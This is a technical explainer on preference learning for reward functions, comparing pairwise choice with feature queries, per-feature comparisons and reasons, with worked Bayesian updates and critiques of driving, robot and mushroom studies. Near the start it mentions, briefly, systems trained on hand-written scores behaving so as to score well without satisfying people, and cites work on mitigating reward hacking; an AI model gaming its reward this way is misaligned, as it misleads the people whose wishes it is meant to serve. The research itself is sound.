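# Richer feedback for preference learning: feature queries and trajectory segmentation compared with pairwise choice

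## What a pairwise choice tells the learner and what it leaves out

Preference learning methods use a person's judgements about examples to teach a machine what that person wants. In the version common in robotics, the user sees two ways of carrying out a task, such as two short drives along the same stretch of road, and chooses the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and then plans the machine's actions or trains it to score well under that rule.

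In a pairwise choice, a person says which of two examples is better. People answer quickly, but each answer carries little information. Researchers have therefore tried questions that get more information from the same examples. If the examples are two drives, they might ask which property of the drives decided the choice, or at which moment one drive went wrong. Such questions take more of the user's time and thought, and researchers can compare them with pairwise choice to measure whether the extra information is worth the effort.

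### Why designers ask for choices

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A simple hand-written score often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote it.

Another route is demonstration, in which the user performs the task and the program works out which reward function would explain the performance. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to guide a robot arm with many joints through a good motion, to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or even to say how much numerical reward a manoeuvre deserves. With the method in this paper, users only have to compare two drives. The researchers tested it on simulated driving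 and then with real users.

Demonstrations can misrepresent what people want even when they are easy to give. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator and later brought them back as passengers. Each rode with four driving styles, one of which was their own, though they were not told this. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own and to believe that the style they preferred was their own. A car that copied their driving would therefore have been less defensive than they tended to prefer. With only 15 students, most of them under 25, the study cannot show how large this effect is among drivers in general, but it makes it plausible that people recognise driving they like without being able to produce it.

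In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied learning from comparisons, an idea already several years old, to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn complex behaviour by trial and error. Contractors given a sentence or two of instruction compared video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A separate set of 900 answers, gathered in less than an hour, was enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The team preferred choices to scores because people gave choices more consistently. Choices also worked much better as training data in the robotics tasks, even when a program supplied exact scores, though neither had a consistent advantage in Atari video games.

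A pairwise choice takes the user three to five seconds, so a richer question that takes fifteen seconds has to give the learner as much information as three to five pairwise choices would.

Pairwise choice is still the default in 2026. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings. Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, had collected more than five million votes by February.

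### From a choice to a belief about weights

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as ten seconds of a car's driving: where the car was at each instant and what it did. A feature is a measurable property of that behaviour that may matter to the user. The driving features that Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used include the car's speed, its distance to other cars and its position in the lane. The usual reward function in this line of work is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

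R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ₁(ξ) is the total of the first feature along it, and w₁ is the weight, which measures how much that feature matters to this user. The designer fixes the features in advance, so the learner only has to find the weights and needs few answers. However, it can't learn a weight for a property the designer left out. Christiano and colleagues avoided choosing features in advance by training a neural network to compute the reward, but they needed hundreds or thousands of answers.

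People do not always choose the option they would score higher, so the learner also needs a rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(user chooses A over B, given w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(A) − R(B)]))

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the user picks the trajectory with the higher reward. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of picking the higher-reward trajectory approaches 1. Researchers can estimate β from the answers of people whose weights they already roughly know. In a small pilot, Basu, Singhal and Dragan found an average of about 1.6 for plain comparisons. This value depends on the scale of the features and weights, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

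The formula depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with a linear reward, learning from choices therefore becomes a logistic regression on the feature differences, and the data can identify only those combinations of weights that change a reward difference. If two drives keep equally close to the centre of the lane, the user's choice between them carries no information about how much lane-keeping matters.

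The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it can be wrong. Human raters make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better clip is, whereas under the formula the error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that the user answers at random. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out exactly which patterns of preference the formula can represent. It proves that when the real pattern is not among them, training finds the closest one that is, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learner still gets a usable score, but the score depends partly on which pairs someone chose to show.

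The learner keeps a belief, a probability for each possible set of weights. After an answer it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each candidate by the probability that a user with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales so that everything sums to one:

new belief(w) ∝ old belief(w) · P(answer, given w)

### One answer, worked through

Suppose a user compares two drives, and trajectory A has 2 more units of clearance from other cars and 1 more unit of speed than trajectory B. The learner considers only three weightings of these two features, all equally likely at the start, and β = 1. The user chooses A.

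| Weights (clearance, speed) | A's lead in reward | Probability of choosing A | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The choice of A barely changes the learner's belief about what the user cares about, because a user who cares only about clearance and a user who cares only about speed would both probably have picked A.

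Expected information gain puts a number on this before the user answers. It is the amount by which the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights, in bits. One bit is what a fair yes-or-no question yields when the answer is certain to be right. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it in a form that is easy to compute:

expected gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

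H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. When one of two answers has probability p, H equals −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p). The first H term is the learner's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, because the user is unsure or makes mistakes. Subtracting it removes the uncertainty due only to noise.

In the example, the three weightings together put the chance of A at 0.81, so the first term is 0.702 bits. The second term averages 0.684 bits, which leaves an expected gain of about 0.02 bits, while identifying one of three equally likely weightings takes log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. Most of the expected gain comes from the chance that the user picks B, which would have shifted the belief to 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. The more likely answer, A, lowers the uncertainty by only about 0.004 bits.

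The learner gains little partly because of this particular pair. All three weightings rank A above B, so a user who never made mistakes would pick A whichever weighting was true, and the learner would gain nothing. If A led by 2 units on clearance and trailed by 2 on speed, the expected gain would rise to about 0.32 bits, which is why methods for selecting the pair matter so much. However the pair is selected, a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL* about a similar pair, in which one car speeds up at an intersection and another slows down.

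### The reason behind the choice

The limit on what a choice can tell the learner matters more because the user often knows the reason for the choice, such as the clearance, and a pairwise question gives them no way to state it.

The missing information matters in new situations. Suppose the car comes up behind a slow lorry and can either hang back or squeeze past at speed. The weighting (1, 0) favours hanging back and (0, 1) favours passing, but the choice of A does little to show which weighting is right. More choices will eventually distinguish the two if some of the pairs trade clearance against speed. With seven features, as in the driving study by Basu, Singhal and Dragan, there are many more such conflicts, and each answer still combines all the features into one choice. They describe comparisons as much easier for users than demonstrations but "far less informative". Asking the user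 which of the two features mattered more would give direct evidence for choosing between the three weightings.

### The moment that decided it

The choice also doesn't show where along the trajectory A did better. All of A's extra clearance may have come from one careful merge in the sixth second, or A may have kept slightly more room throughout. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the totals, so both cases produce the same update. Working out which steps account for an overall preference is called the credit assignment problem.

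The problem is fairly mild when the list of features is fixed. The learner can read the clearance at each second from the recording, and once it knows the weights, it knows the reward of every step. It still loses information when good and bad stretches cancel. A drive with a good merge and harsh braking may narrowly win or lose the comparison, and the user reports only the net result.

The problem is worse when a neural network has to infer the reward of each step. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) shows that very different per-step rewards fit the same choice equally well, as long as their sums agree. Standard training methods then use those per-step rewards to improve the machine's behaviour, even though the data don't determine them. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a network learning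 from such choices on a simulated box-closing task gave nearly the same reward to every step of a segment (a continuous stretch of a trajectory), and so missed the steps that mattered.

Gao and colleagues then supplied the missing information by using a single expert demonstration to estimate which steps mattered. With 100 choices, this raised the robot's success rate at closing the box from 1.6% to 46.8%. On a lever-pulling task, the ordinary method already succeeded 98% of the time, and the extra information made no visible difference. Knowing which steps matter can therefore help a lot, but only on some tasks. The demonstration also added expert knowledge that the choices did not contain, so the box-closing gain is an imperfect guide to how much a user's own marks would help.

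Taranovic and colleagues argue that missing detail is only part of the explanation, and that much of the damage comes from training a model on whole segments and then using it to evaluate single steps. Their method uses whole segments throughout, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks without asking the user for any more information. A richer question therefore has to beat pairwise choice combined with a good algorithm, which is harder than beating pairwise choice with the usual algorithm.

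Designers can also narrow the location down by showing shorter clips. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), comparing short segments resolves credit assignment problems that comparing full trajectories can introduce. But Christiano and colleagues found that when clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips gave the learner more information per answer but less per frame, and the team chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

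The other remedy is to ask the user directly. Lambert notes that for language models, richer forms of feedback are harder to collect and not widely used, so the burden of proof is on those who propose them. The main candidates differ in which of the two gaps they address.

| Form of question | What the user provides | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice (baseline) | The better of two trajectories | Neither |
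| Feature query | The feature most responsible for the preference | Why |
| Per-feature comparison | The better trajectory on each feature separately | Why |
| Reason in words | A free explanation of the preference | Mainly why; also where, if the user mentions a moment |
| Segment marking | Good and bad labels on stretches of one trajectory | Where |
| Segment-by-segment comparison | The better trajectory in each pair of matching segments | Where |

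## Asking which feature decided the choice

A feature query asks the user which feature was most responsible for a preference. Researchers had already asked people about features when training classifiers and teaching robots skills, and in 2018 Basu and colleagues adapted the idea to learning a reward function. Users watched two simulated drives and chose the better one, as in an ordinary pairwise choice, then said which of the seven features in the reward function "is most responsible for the difference in your preference between these two trajectories". Basu and colleagues call this pair of questions a rich query.

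The user has just watched both drives, so the extra time the second question takes is mostly spent thinking of the reason. With seven features to pick from, the answer could carry up to log₂7, or about 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for the choice. In practice it carries less, because people make mistakes and the learner can often guess the answer from how the two drives differ.

### How the answer changes the belief

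The learner needs a rule for how likely a user with given weights is to name each feature. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that did most to separate the two trajectories in reward. They score each feature by multiplying its weight by the size of the gap between the two trajectories on that feature. A softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities, then makes the highest-scoring feature the likeliest answer:

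P(user names f, given w) = exp(β′ · w_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|) / Σᵢ exp(β′ · wᵢ · |Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|)

The rationality parameter for feature answers, β′, is separate from the β for choices because people may be better at one kind of answer than the other. Since the score includes the gap, the answer concerns this particular pair. If both drives keep the same distance from other cars, even a very cautious user should name something else. A user who ignores the pair and names whatever matters most in general will mislead the learner.

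The learner updates its belief by multiplying the probability of the choice by the probability of the feature answer. In the earlier example, trajectory A had 2 more units of clearance and 1 more unit of speed than B, and the user chose A. Suppose the user now names clearance and both rationality parameters are 1.

| Weights (clearance, speed) | Probability of naming clearance | Belief after choosing A | Belief after also naming clearance |
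|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The choice had left the three weightings almost equally likely. After the feature answer, the clearance-only weighting is about four times as likely as the speed-only one. If the user had named speed, the three probabilities would have been 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. The expected information gain is about 0.20 bits from the feature question and about 0.02 bits from the choice. Without the feature answer, the learner would need about six more choices of A on similar pairs to separate the clearance-only user from the speed-only user equally well. At three to five seconds per choice, that would take the user roughly 20 to 30 seconds.

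The feature question looks especially useful on this pair, though, because A is better on both features and the choice alone provides little information. On the alternative pair, where A leads by 2 units on clearance and trails by 2 on speed, the choice alone provides 0.32 bits. A learner that can find such pairs has less need to ask the feature question.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula as printed works properly only when no weight is negative. Suppose a user only wants to go slowly, with a weight of 0 on clearance and −1 on speed. Given the pair in which A has more clearance but is slower, this user will probably choose A because it is slower. The formula, however, multiplies −1 by the speed gap of 2 and gives only a 12% chance that the user names speed. Taking the absolute value of the whole product, |w_f · (Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B))|, raises the chance to 88%. Basu and colleagues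 do this in a later formula for estimating how reliably people answer, so the earlier version may be a mistake.

Anyone implementing the method should use the corrected formula in the later version. Suppose the learner adds (0, −1), which describes a user who prefers to go slowly, to the three weightings in the table. It treats all four as equally likely, then sees the user choose A and name speed. The corrected formula gives (0, −1) a probability of 0.63. The printed formula gives it 0.19 and gives the highest probability to (0.5, 0.5), which describes a user who likes speed. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by defining a feature so that everybody wants more of it, such as closeness to the centre of the lane. That doesn't work for speed, because some passengers want more of it and others less.

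The method also treats the choice and the feature answer as independent once the weights are known. Basu and colleagues made this assumption so that people who choose the wrong trajectory by mistake can still tell the learner which feature mattered. But it can count the same information twice. On the pair that trades clearance against speed, with the three original weightings, the choice and the feature answer are each worth 0.32 bits alone and, under this assumption, 0.52 bits together. Clearance is A's only advantage, though, so if the user's reason is consistent with the choice, the learner can already infer it from the choice.

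The paper mentions an alternative in which a feature is a plausible answer only if it favours the chosen trajectory. Under that rule, the feature question would add no information on the trade-off pair, but it would still add about 0.16 bits on the original pair, where A is ahead on both features. Feature queries therefore help most when one trajectory is ahead on several features at once, which happens often with seven features.

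### Tests with simulated users

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, programs that answer from a known reward function. The seven driving features were distance to the lane centre, distance to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane, and reversing. The researchers built a pool of 7,000 queries by combining 40 traffic situations with 19 plausible reward functions, after discarding functions that, for example, rewarded crashing. Each drive was optimal under some reward function. The team ran rich queries and plain choices for up to 40 queries each, on 20 different true weightings of the features. In both cases, the learner selected the queries with the highest expected usefulness.

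When the simulated users made no errors, rich queries did better on all four measures of accuracy. The learner gave more probability to the true weights and to weights close to them, and its best guess was closer to the truth. Regret was also lower. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one, so it measures what a passenger would notice.

Rich queries made the learner much more confident in the true weights, but improved the cars' driving less. Judging by the reported test statistics, the type of query explained roughly a third of the otherwise unexplained variation in the probability the learner assigned to the true weights, but only about 1% of that in regret. This difference is plausible because several similar weightings can lead to the same driving.

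In the team's small pilot with real people, β was about 1.6 for plain choices, and the average β′ for feature answers was 3.8. More surprisingly, the average β for choices was 5.65 when people also answered feature queries. If the rewards of two drives differ by 0.5, a person with a β of 1.6 picks the better one 69% of the time, and a person with a β of 5.65 picks it 94% of the time.

Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully. Pilot participants gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that feature queries improved their ability to compare the drives. But the two methods also showed them different pairs. The rich-query method favoured pairs with small differences in very few features. Such pairs make the feature answer more useful and, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge, may also make the choice easier.

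The small differences could also inflate β without any change in accuracy. The choice formula multiplies β by the gap in reward, so the same success rate on closer pairs produces a higher β. Someone who picks the better drive 90% of the time gets a β of 2.2 if the rewards differ by 1, and 5.5 if they differ by 0.4. To test whether giving reasons makes choices more accurate, researchers would have to show the same pairs with and without the feature question.

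If the improvement comes from the pairs themselves, designers can get it without asking users for reasons. Bıyık and colleagues tested a selection rule that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than any other, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. The user only has to choose, and the learner can infer fairly well which feature decided the choice.

With error-prone simulated users, Basu and colleagues again found rich queries better on every measure. They ran each combination of true weighting and query type 100 times. But following the pilot, they gave the two methods different values of β for the choice, so the result reflects both the feature answers and a difference in how reliably the users chose. It is also unclear which method this favoured, because one plot's caption lists β as 5 for plain choices and 2 for rich queries, the reverse of the pilot's order. The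 test with error-free users is better evidence that the feature answers themselves help.

### When users are less reliable than the learner assumes

A designer has to set β′ before knowing how well a particular user can give reasons. Basu and colleagues fixed the learner's assumed β′ at 2.5, below the pilot's estimate, and varied the simulated users' true reliability from random answers to perfect ones. Performance ranged from about the level of plain choices, when the feature answers were random, to the level reached with error-free users. These results suggest that asking users which feature decided their choice carries little risk, even if their answers are unreliable.

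That test was lenient in that the simulated users never made a mistake in their choices, so the steady correct evidence from those choices could outweigh misleading reasons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares several types of feedback, in simulation and with real people, and finds that overestimating people's reliability can severely reduce accuracy and increase regret. It recommends estimating the rationality parameter from real data for each type of feedback. For a feature query, this means fitting β′ separately, or choosing a low value when there are no data.

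### Letting users say "I don't know"

Sometimes no feature stands out, and a forced answer is close to a guess. Basu and colleagues let simulated users skip the feature question when all features were about equally likely to be their answer. With seven features, an equal share is about 14%, and a simulated user skipped if every feature's probability was between about 8% and 21%. The researchers set the width of that range from a pilot. After a skip, the learner used only the choice.

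Allowing skips raised the probability of the true weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016, and the total probability of weights close to the truth from 0.6 to at least 0.8 (the paper gives both 0.8 and 0.9). The researchers then had the learner predict skips when selecting queries, to avoid wasting questions on pairs likely to produce a skip, but the two figures fell to 0.003 and 0.23, about as poor as asking no feature questions. All these numbers come from a single true weighting, averaged over 100 runs, so they are weak evidence about other users.

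Basu and colleagues suspect that the prediction of skips worked badly with their rule for selecting queries, called volume removal, which favours questions expected to rule out the most candidate weights. Another cause may be that their learner ignored skips, even though a skip suggests that the features contributed about equally. Bıyık and colleagues let users answer "About Equal" when choosing, and gave that answer its own probability under each set of weights so the learner could update its belief from it. Simulated users then made fewer wrong choices, and the learner did better. This option concerns the choice rather than the reason for it, but a skipped feature question could be treated the same way. Until someone tests that, the safer design is to allow skipping but not try to predict skips when selecting queries.

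### What happened with real users

Ten undergraduate and graduate students, all with at least a year's driving experience, took part in the main study by Basu and colleagues. Each made 20 plain pairwise choices and answered 20 rich queries, in which they could skip the feature question. The program learned one reward function from each set. Because a real person's true weights can't be observed, the researchers had the participants judge the results. In each of 10 new traffic situations, participants saw the best drive under each of their two reward functions and chose between the two drives.

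Participants chose the drive learned from rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on how well it matched what they wanted and expected, how much they would like to ride in the car, and how well it combined safety and efficiency. These results are stronger evidence than the simulations because the participants did not have to answer feature queries according to the formula.

The 74% comes from about 100 choices, which are not independent because each participant judged the same two reward functions ten times. A lucky or unlucky result in learning would affect all ten of that participant's choices. The study therefore effectively has ten comparisons of the two methods, all among students who were comfortable with feature queries. It shows that the method can work, but the size of the advantage among ordinary drivers remains very uncertain.

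Participants did not seem to mind the extra question. On a seven-point scale, they rated it an average of 5.8 for usefulness, 5.9 for showing how the car worked, and 6.3 for helping them compare the drives. They agreed that they would answer feature queries to help the car learn, even though it was extra work. People may be more patient during a short laboratory session than when setting up their own car.

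The comparison also gave rich queries the advantage of more user effort. Basu and colleagues matched the number of queries, so a participant who skipped nothing gave 40 answers in the rich condition and 20 in the other. If naming a feature takes as long as watching and comparing two drives, the user could have made 40 plain choices in the same time, but if it takes only a few seconds because the drives are fresh in mind, the comparison is close to fair. The study did not match the two methods by time, so it can't show which gives better results per minute.

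### Features that users can understand

A feature query works only if the user can recognise the real reason in the list. Basu and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation. Lane position and speed are easy to explain, but a feature a neural network learned from camera images may have no name. The method also assumes that people know what decided their choice.

Hand-picked features can be a problem too. In *FARPLS* (2024), people compared videos of a robot arm picking up and placing objects. They found it hard to say which features should take priority, and four would have ignored some specialised measures of the arm's motion because these seemed unimportant or hard to interpret. All the participants put safety or efficiency among their top concerns, but these are broader than the quantities a robot usually measures, such as the smallest distance between a can and the edge of the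 table. If a user answers "safety", the designer still has to decide which measured features that refers to.

One solution is to let annotators write the list of features. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators name the qualities they consider relevant, such as speed or carefulness, and say which trajectory is better on each. A model that takes these descriptions as input then scores trajectories on those qualities. This removes the fixed list, but annotators have to think of the qualities and make several judgements per pair.

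### Using reasons with neural networks

The formula for feature answers needs a weight for each feature, so it works with a linear reward function but not with a neural network that computes reward less transparently. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) considers the feature query the closest earlier work to his own from the user's point of view, but criticises its restriction to linear rewards and complete trajectories. His users mark the time steps that mattered to their choice, which they can do without understanding the features.

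*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preset reasons but changes how the learner uses them. People compared two paths of a simulated off-road robot and ticked one or more reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The team trained a neural network on 350 such queries, holding back a tenth to check it. The network has two outputs, one for the reward and one that predicts the ticked reasons. Both use the same internal description of the robot's behaviour, so training the network to predict the reasons tends to make that description capture what people care about. Unlike in the linear method, a reason does not directly change a particular weight.

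The researchers then trained the robot on a mixture of the ordinary task reward and the learned reward, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. They compared four ways of training the network, with additions that included the reasons and a smoothing penalty. The penalty discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, and requires nothing from the user. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, and the percentage of blind comparisons in which three annotators preferred its path.

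| Training data and method | Success (0.1) | Preferred (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

Compared with choices alone, the reasons helped a great deal, especially in the annotators' judgements. But smoothing alone did better than reasons alone on success and on the annotators' preferences, slightly at the 0.1 setting and by about 13 and 15 percentage points at 0.2. Adding reasons to smoothing raised success slightly at one setting, lowered it at the other, and left the annotators' preferences almost unchanged. It did increase the robot's average distance from obstacles at both settings, from 1.80 to 1.99 and from 2.05 to 2.18, but the first increase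 was smaller than the variation between runs. A designer using a neural network should therefore try smoothing, which needs no extra input from users, before asking them to tick boxes.

### Telling the user which feature to consider

The learner can also name the feature instead of asking the user to. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot has already watched demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. It uses a method from earlier work to estimate which features the demonstrations left unclear. It then selects pairs that differ on those features and displays a message asking the user to concentrate on them when choosing. The user still gives only one answer, so learning the reason for the choice requires no extra response.

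The message removes every other feature from the choice formula. If the user in the running example considers clearance alone, the chance of choosing A is 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 under the three weightings. The choice then gives about 0.09 bits of information, up from 0.02. A feature query on the same pair gives more, 0.20 bits, but needs a second answer.

Merker and colleagues tested this on 12 people, each of whom made 10 choices in each of two tasks under four conditions. They told participants what should matter in the robot's behavior and showed them examples, so they could measure how well the program recovered a known reward function. Concentrating the robot's initial uncertainty on the unclear features improved recovery, as did the message, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier with the message and reported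 a lower workload, although they did not rank the versions with messages significantly higher overall. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of unclear features, whereas a deployed robot would sometimes direct people to the wrong feature.

The message has a drawback that a feature query avoids. A user who looks only at clearance no longer shows how much speed they would give up for it. In simulations with one unclear feature, the message sped up learning at first, but accuracy then declined with more answers, because none helped the learner balance that feature against the others. Some participants noticed the same difficulty. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the unclear features become settled, but have not yet worked out when.

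## Asking for a preference on each feature

In a feature query, the user names one feature per pair of examples, which gives the learner little information about the other features. In a per-feature comparison, the user says which of two examples is better overall, and then which is better on each feature. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combined these questions with the user's own short description of the features that mattered.

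In the main task, a user teaches a program which mushrooms are worth picking. Each mushroom has features such as colour, shape and smell. The method can help explain why one mushroom is better than another, but because the examples are single items instead of trajectories, there is no need to find which part of a trajectory made it better.

### Combining two kinds of comparison

The reward function is again a weighted sum, except that each feature value first gets a score, such as how good a green mushroom is. The program learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows when the model gives low probability to the user's actual answers. Peng and colleagues mix two losses:

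choice loss = −log P(the user's overall choice)

feature loss = −Σⱼ log P(the user's answer on feature j)

total loss = (1 − λ) · choice loss + λ · feature loss

Both probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula. The choice loss uses the difference in total reward, and the feature loss uses the difference in score on one feature at a time. If the model scores A's smell 2 points above B's, A's predicted chance of winning on smell is 88%. The answer "A" then adds 0.13 to the feature loss, and "B" adds 2.13. The mixing weight λ runs from 0 (choices only) to 1 (feature answers only). The paper writes it as β, but it is not a rationality parameter. Peng and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best.

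A per-feature answer shows which value the user likes better, such as a pleasant smell over a neutral one. It doesn't show how much smell matters compared with colour, so the model still has to learn the weights from the overall choices.

This limits what the extra answers can add. Suppose the user in the earlier driving example chooses A overall, then says A is better on both clearance and speed. The learner's probabilities for the three weightings move from 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26, a much smaller shift than when the user named clearance as the deciding feature. The two per-feature questions together have an expected information gain of about 0.11 bits, compared with 0.20 for the single feature query. Per-feature comparisons are more useful when the direction of the user's preference is unknown, for example whether the user likes speed at all.

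The paper's per-feature question has no "about equal" option, so users who don't care about a feature have no good answer. Its simulated user returns 1 if it prefers A and −1 otherwise, which records indifference as a preference for B. If only one feature in six matters, most of the per-feature answers are noise.

The method also assumes that people have preferences about individual features, separate from their preferences about the whole item. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. A passenger might like speed on an empty motorway but dislike it in town, and would struggle to say which of two drives had the better speed without considering everything else about them.

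### Inferring irrelevance from what users leave out

The description helps the learner identify features that don't matter. Peng and colleagues assume that users mention every feature that affected their choice, so the learner can treat any unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that comparison. They call this inference pragmatic, after pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond their literal words.

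The learner uses the inference to create new training examples. In the paper's example, the user compares two items with two features each, ⟨0, 1⟩ and ⟨10, 2⟩. The user prefers the first item and says the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, was the reason. The learner then swaps the two items' values for the second feature and keeps the user's preference, which adds a pair in which ⟨0, 2⟩ is preferred to ⟨10, 1⟩.

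With a weight for each feature, the two pairs require:

original pair: −10w₁ − w₂ > 0

swapped pair: −10w₁ + w₂ > 0

The original choice alone would allow a user who likes poison, with w₁ = 1, as long as w₂ was below −10. The swapped pair rules this out, because both inequalities hold only if w₁ is negative and |w₂| < 10|w₁|. For any given w₁, the combined loss on the two pairs is symmetric in w₂ and lowest at w₂ = 0, so training on both pairs pulls the weight of the unmentioned feature towards zero.

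The number of new pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. If a mushroom has six features and the user mentions one, the program can either swap or keep each of the other five. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the original pair, so one answer can produce up to 31 new pairs. If the user mentions three features, the maximum is seven, and if the user mentions all six, there are none. Swapping a feature that has the same value in both mushrooms changes nothing, so with three equally likely values per feature, mentioning one feature produces about 12 new pairs on average.

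These pairs contain less information than the same number of real answers. The choice carries at most one bit, and a list of which of six features matter carries at most six bits, however many pairs the program writes. But if training gives every pair equal weight, an answer that mentions one feature counts up to 32 times as much as one that mentions all six.

### When the user leaves out something that matters

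Suppose a user gives smell a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 2, and mushroom A is one step better than mushroom B on both. The user picks A, which leads by 3, and says only that it smells better. When the program swaps the colours, A leads by 1 on smell and trails by 2 on colour, so this user would prefer B, but the program still records a preference for A. If the mushrooms differ on all six features, colour is swapped in 16 of the 31 new pairs, and all 16 have the wrong label.

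The omission does harm even when every label is right. If smell had a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, A would still win after the swap. But the 32 pairs would balance out on colour and pull its weight towards zero, even though the user cares about it. Only other answers, in which the user mentions colour or chooses because of it, can correct the weight.

People often leave out features that matter to them. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) had pairs of people play a flight-booking game. One player saw a set of weights for eight flight features and wrote messages to help the other pick the best of three flights. The researchers drew each weight at random from five values, only one of which was zero, so on average more than six of the eight features mattered. Yet one player wrote only "jetblue one". Lin and colleagues found that players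 tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, and sometimes wrote just enough to identify the flight.

That last habit is especially bad for the swap rule. If only one flight is with JetBlue, a player may mention the airline when the real reason was the low price. Lin and colleagues' model allows for this by treating a message partly as identifying a flight and partly as describing what the player likes, so a feature the player doesn't mention can still have weight.

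Peng and colleagues limit the damage by swapping only the values that appear in the pair. They considered a broader rule that treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant in general and lets it take any value. With five unmentioned features and three values each, that rule could generate 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of one comparison.

Merker and colleagues built a robot that asks about features the demonstrations left unclear, but it first has to separate these from irrelevant features. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant to the task, and starts with the belief that a feature's weight is near zero only if the feature is likely to be irrelevant. A designer working with descriptions could similarly swap only the unmentioned features that are unlikely to matter for the task.

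### Accuracy with simulated and real answers

Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users who made no mistakes and always named the right features. The mushrooms had six features with three values each, and one, three or all six features mattered. The researchers compared four kinds of training data: choices alone, choices with per-feature comparisons, choices with descriptions, and all three together. They measured the probability that the learned reward function assigned to the truly best mushroom.

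All three kinds of feedback together reached an accurate reward function with the fewest pairs of mushrooms, and choices alone did worst. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected from the counts of 31, seven and zero new pairs. The paper also reports that descriptions helped for all three types of reward function. This is odd, because an accurate description that mentions all six features produces no swaps. The gain with six relevant features should therefore come from the per-feature comparisons.

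Like the driving study, this experiment compares the conditions by number of pairs, but the difference in effort is larger. For each pair, a user in the plain condition gives one answer, while a user in the full condition gives seven and writes a description. The experiment doesn't show that the extra answers are more useful than six more pairwise choices.

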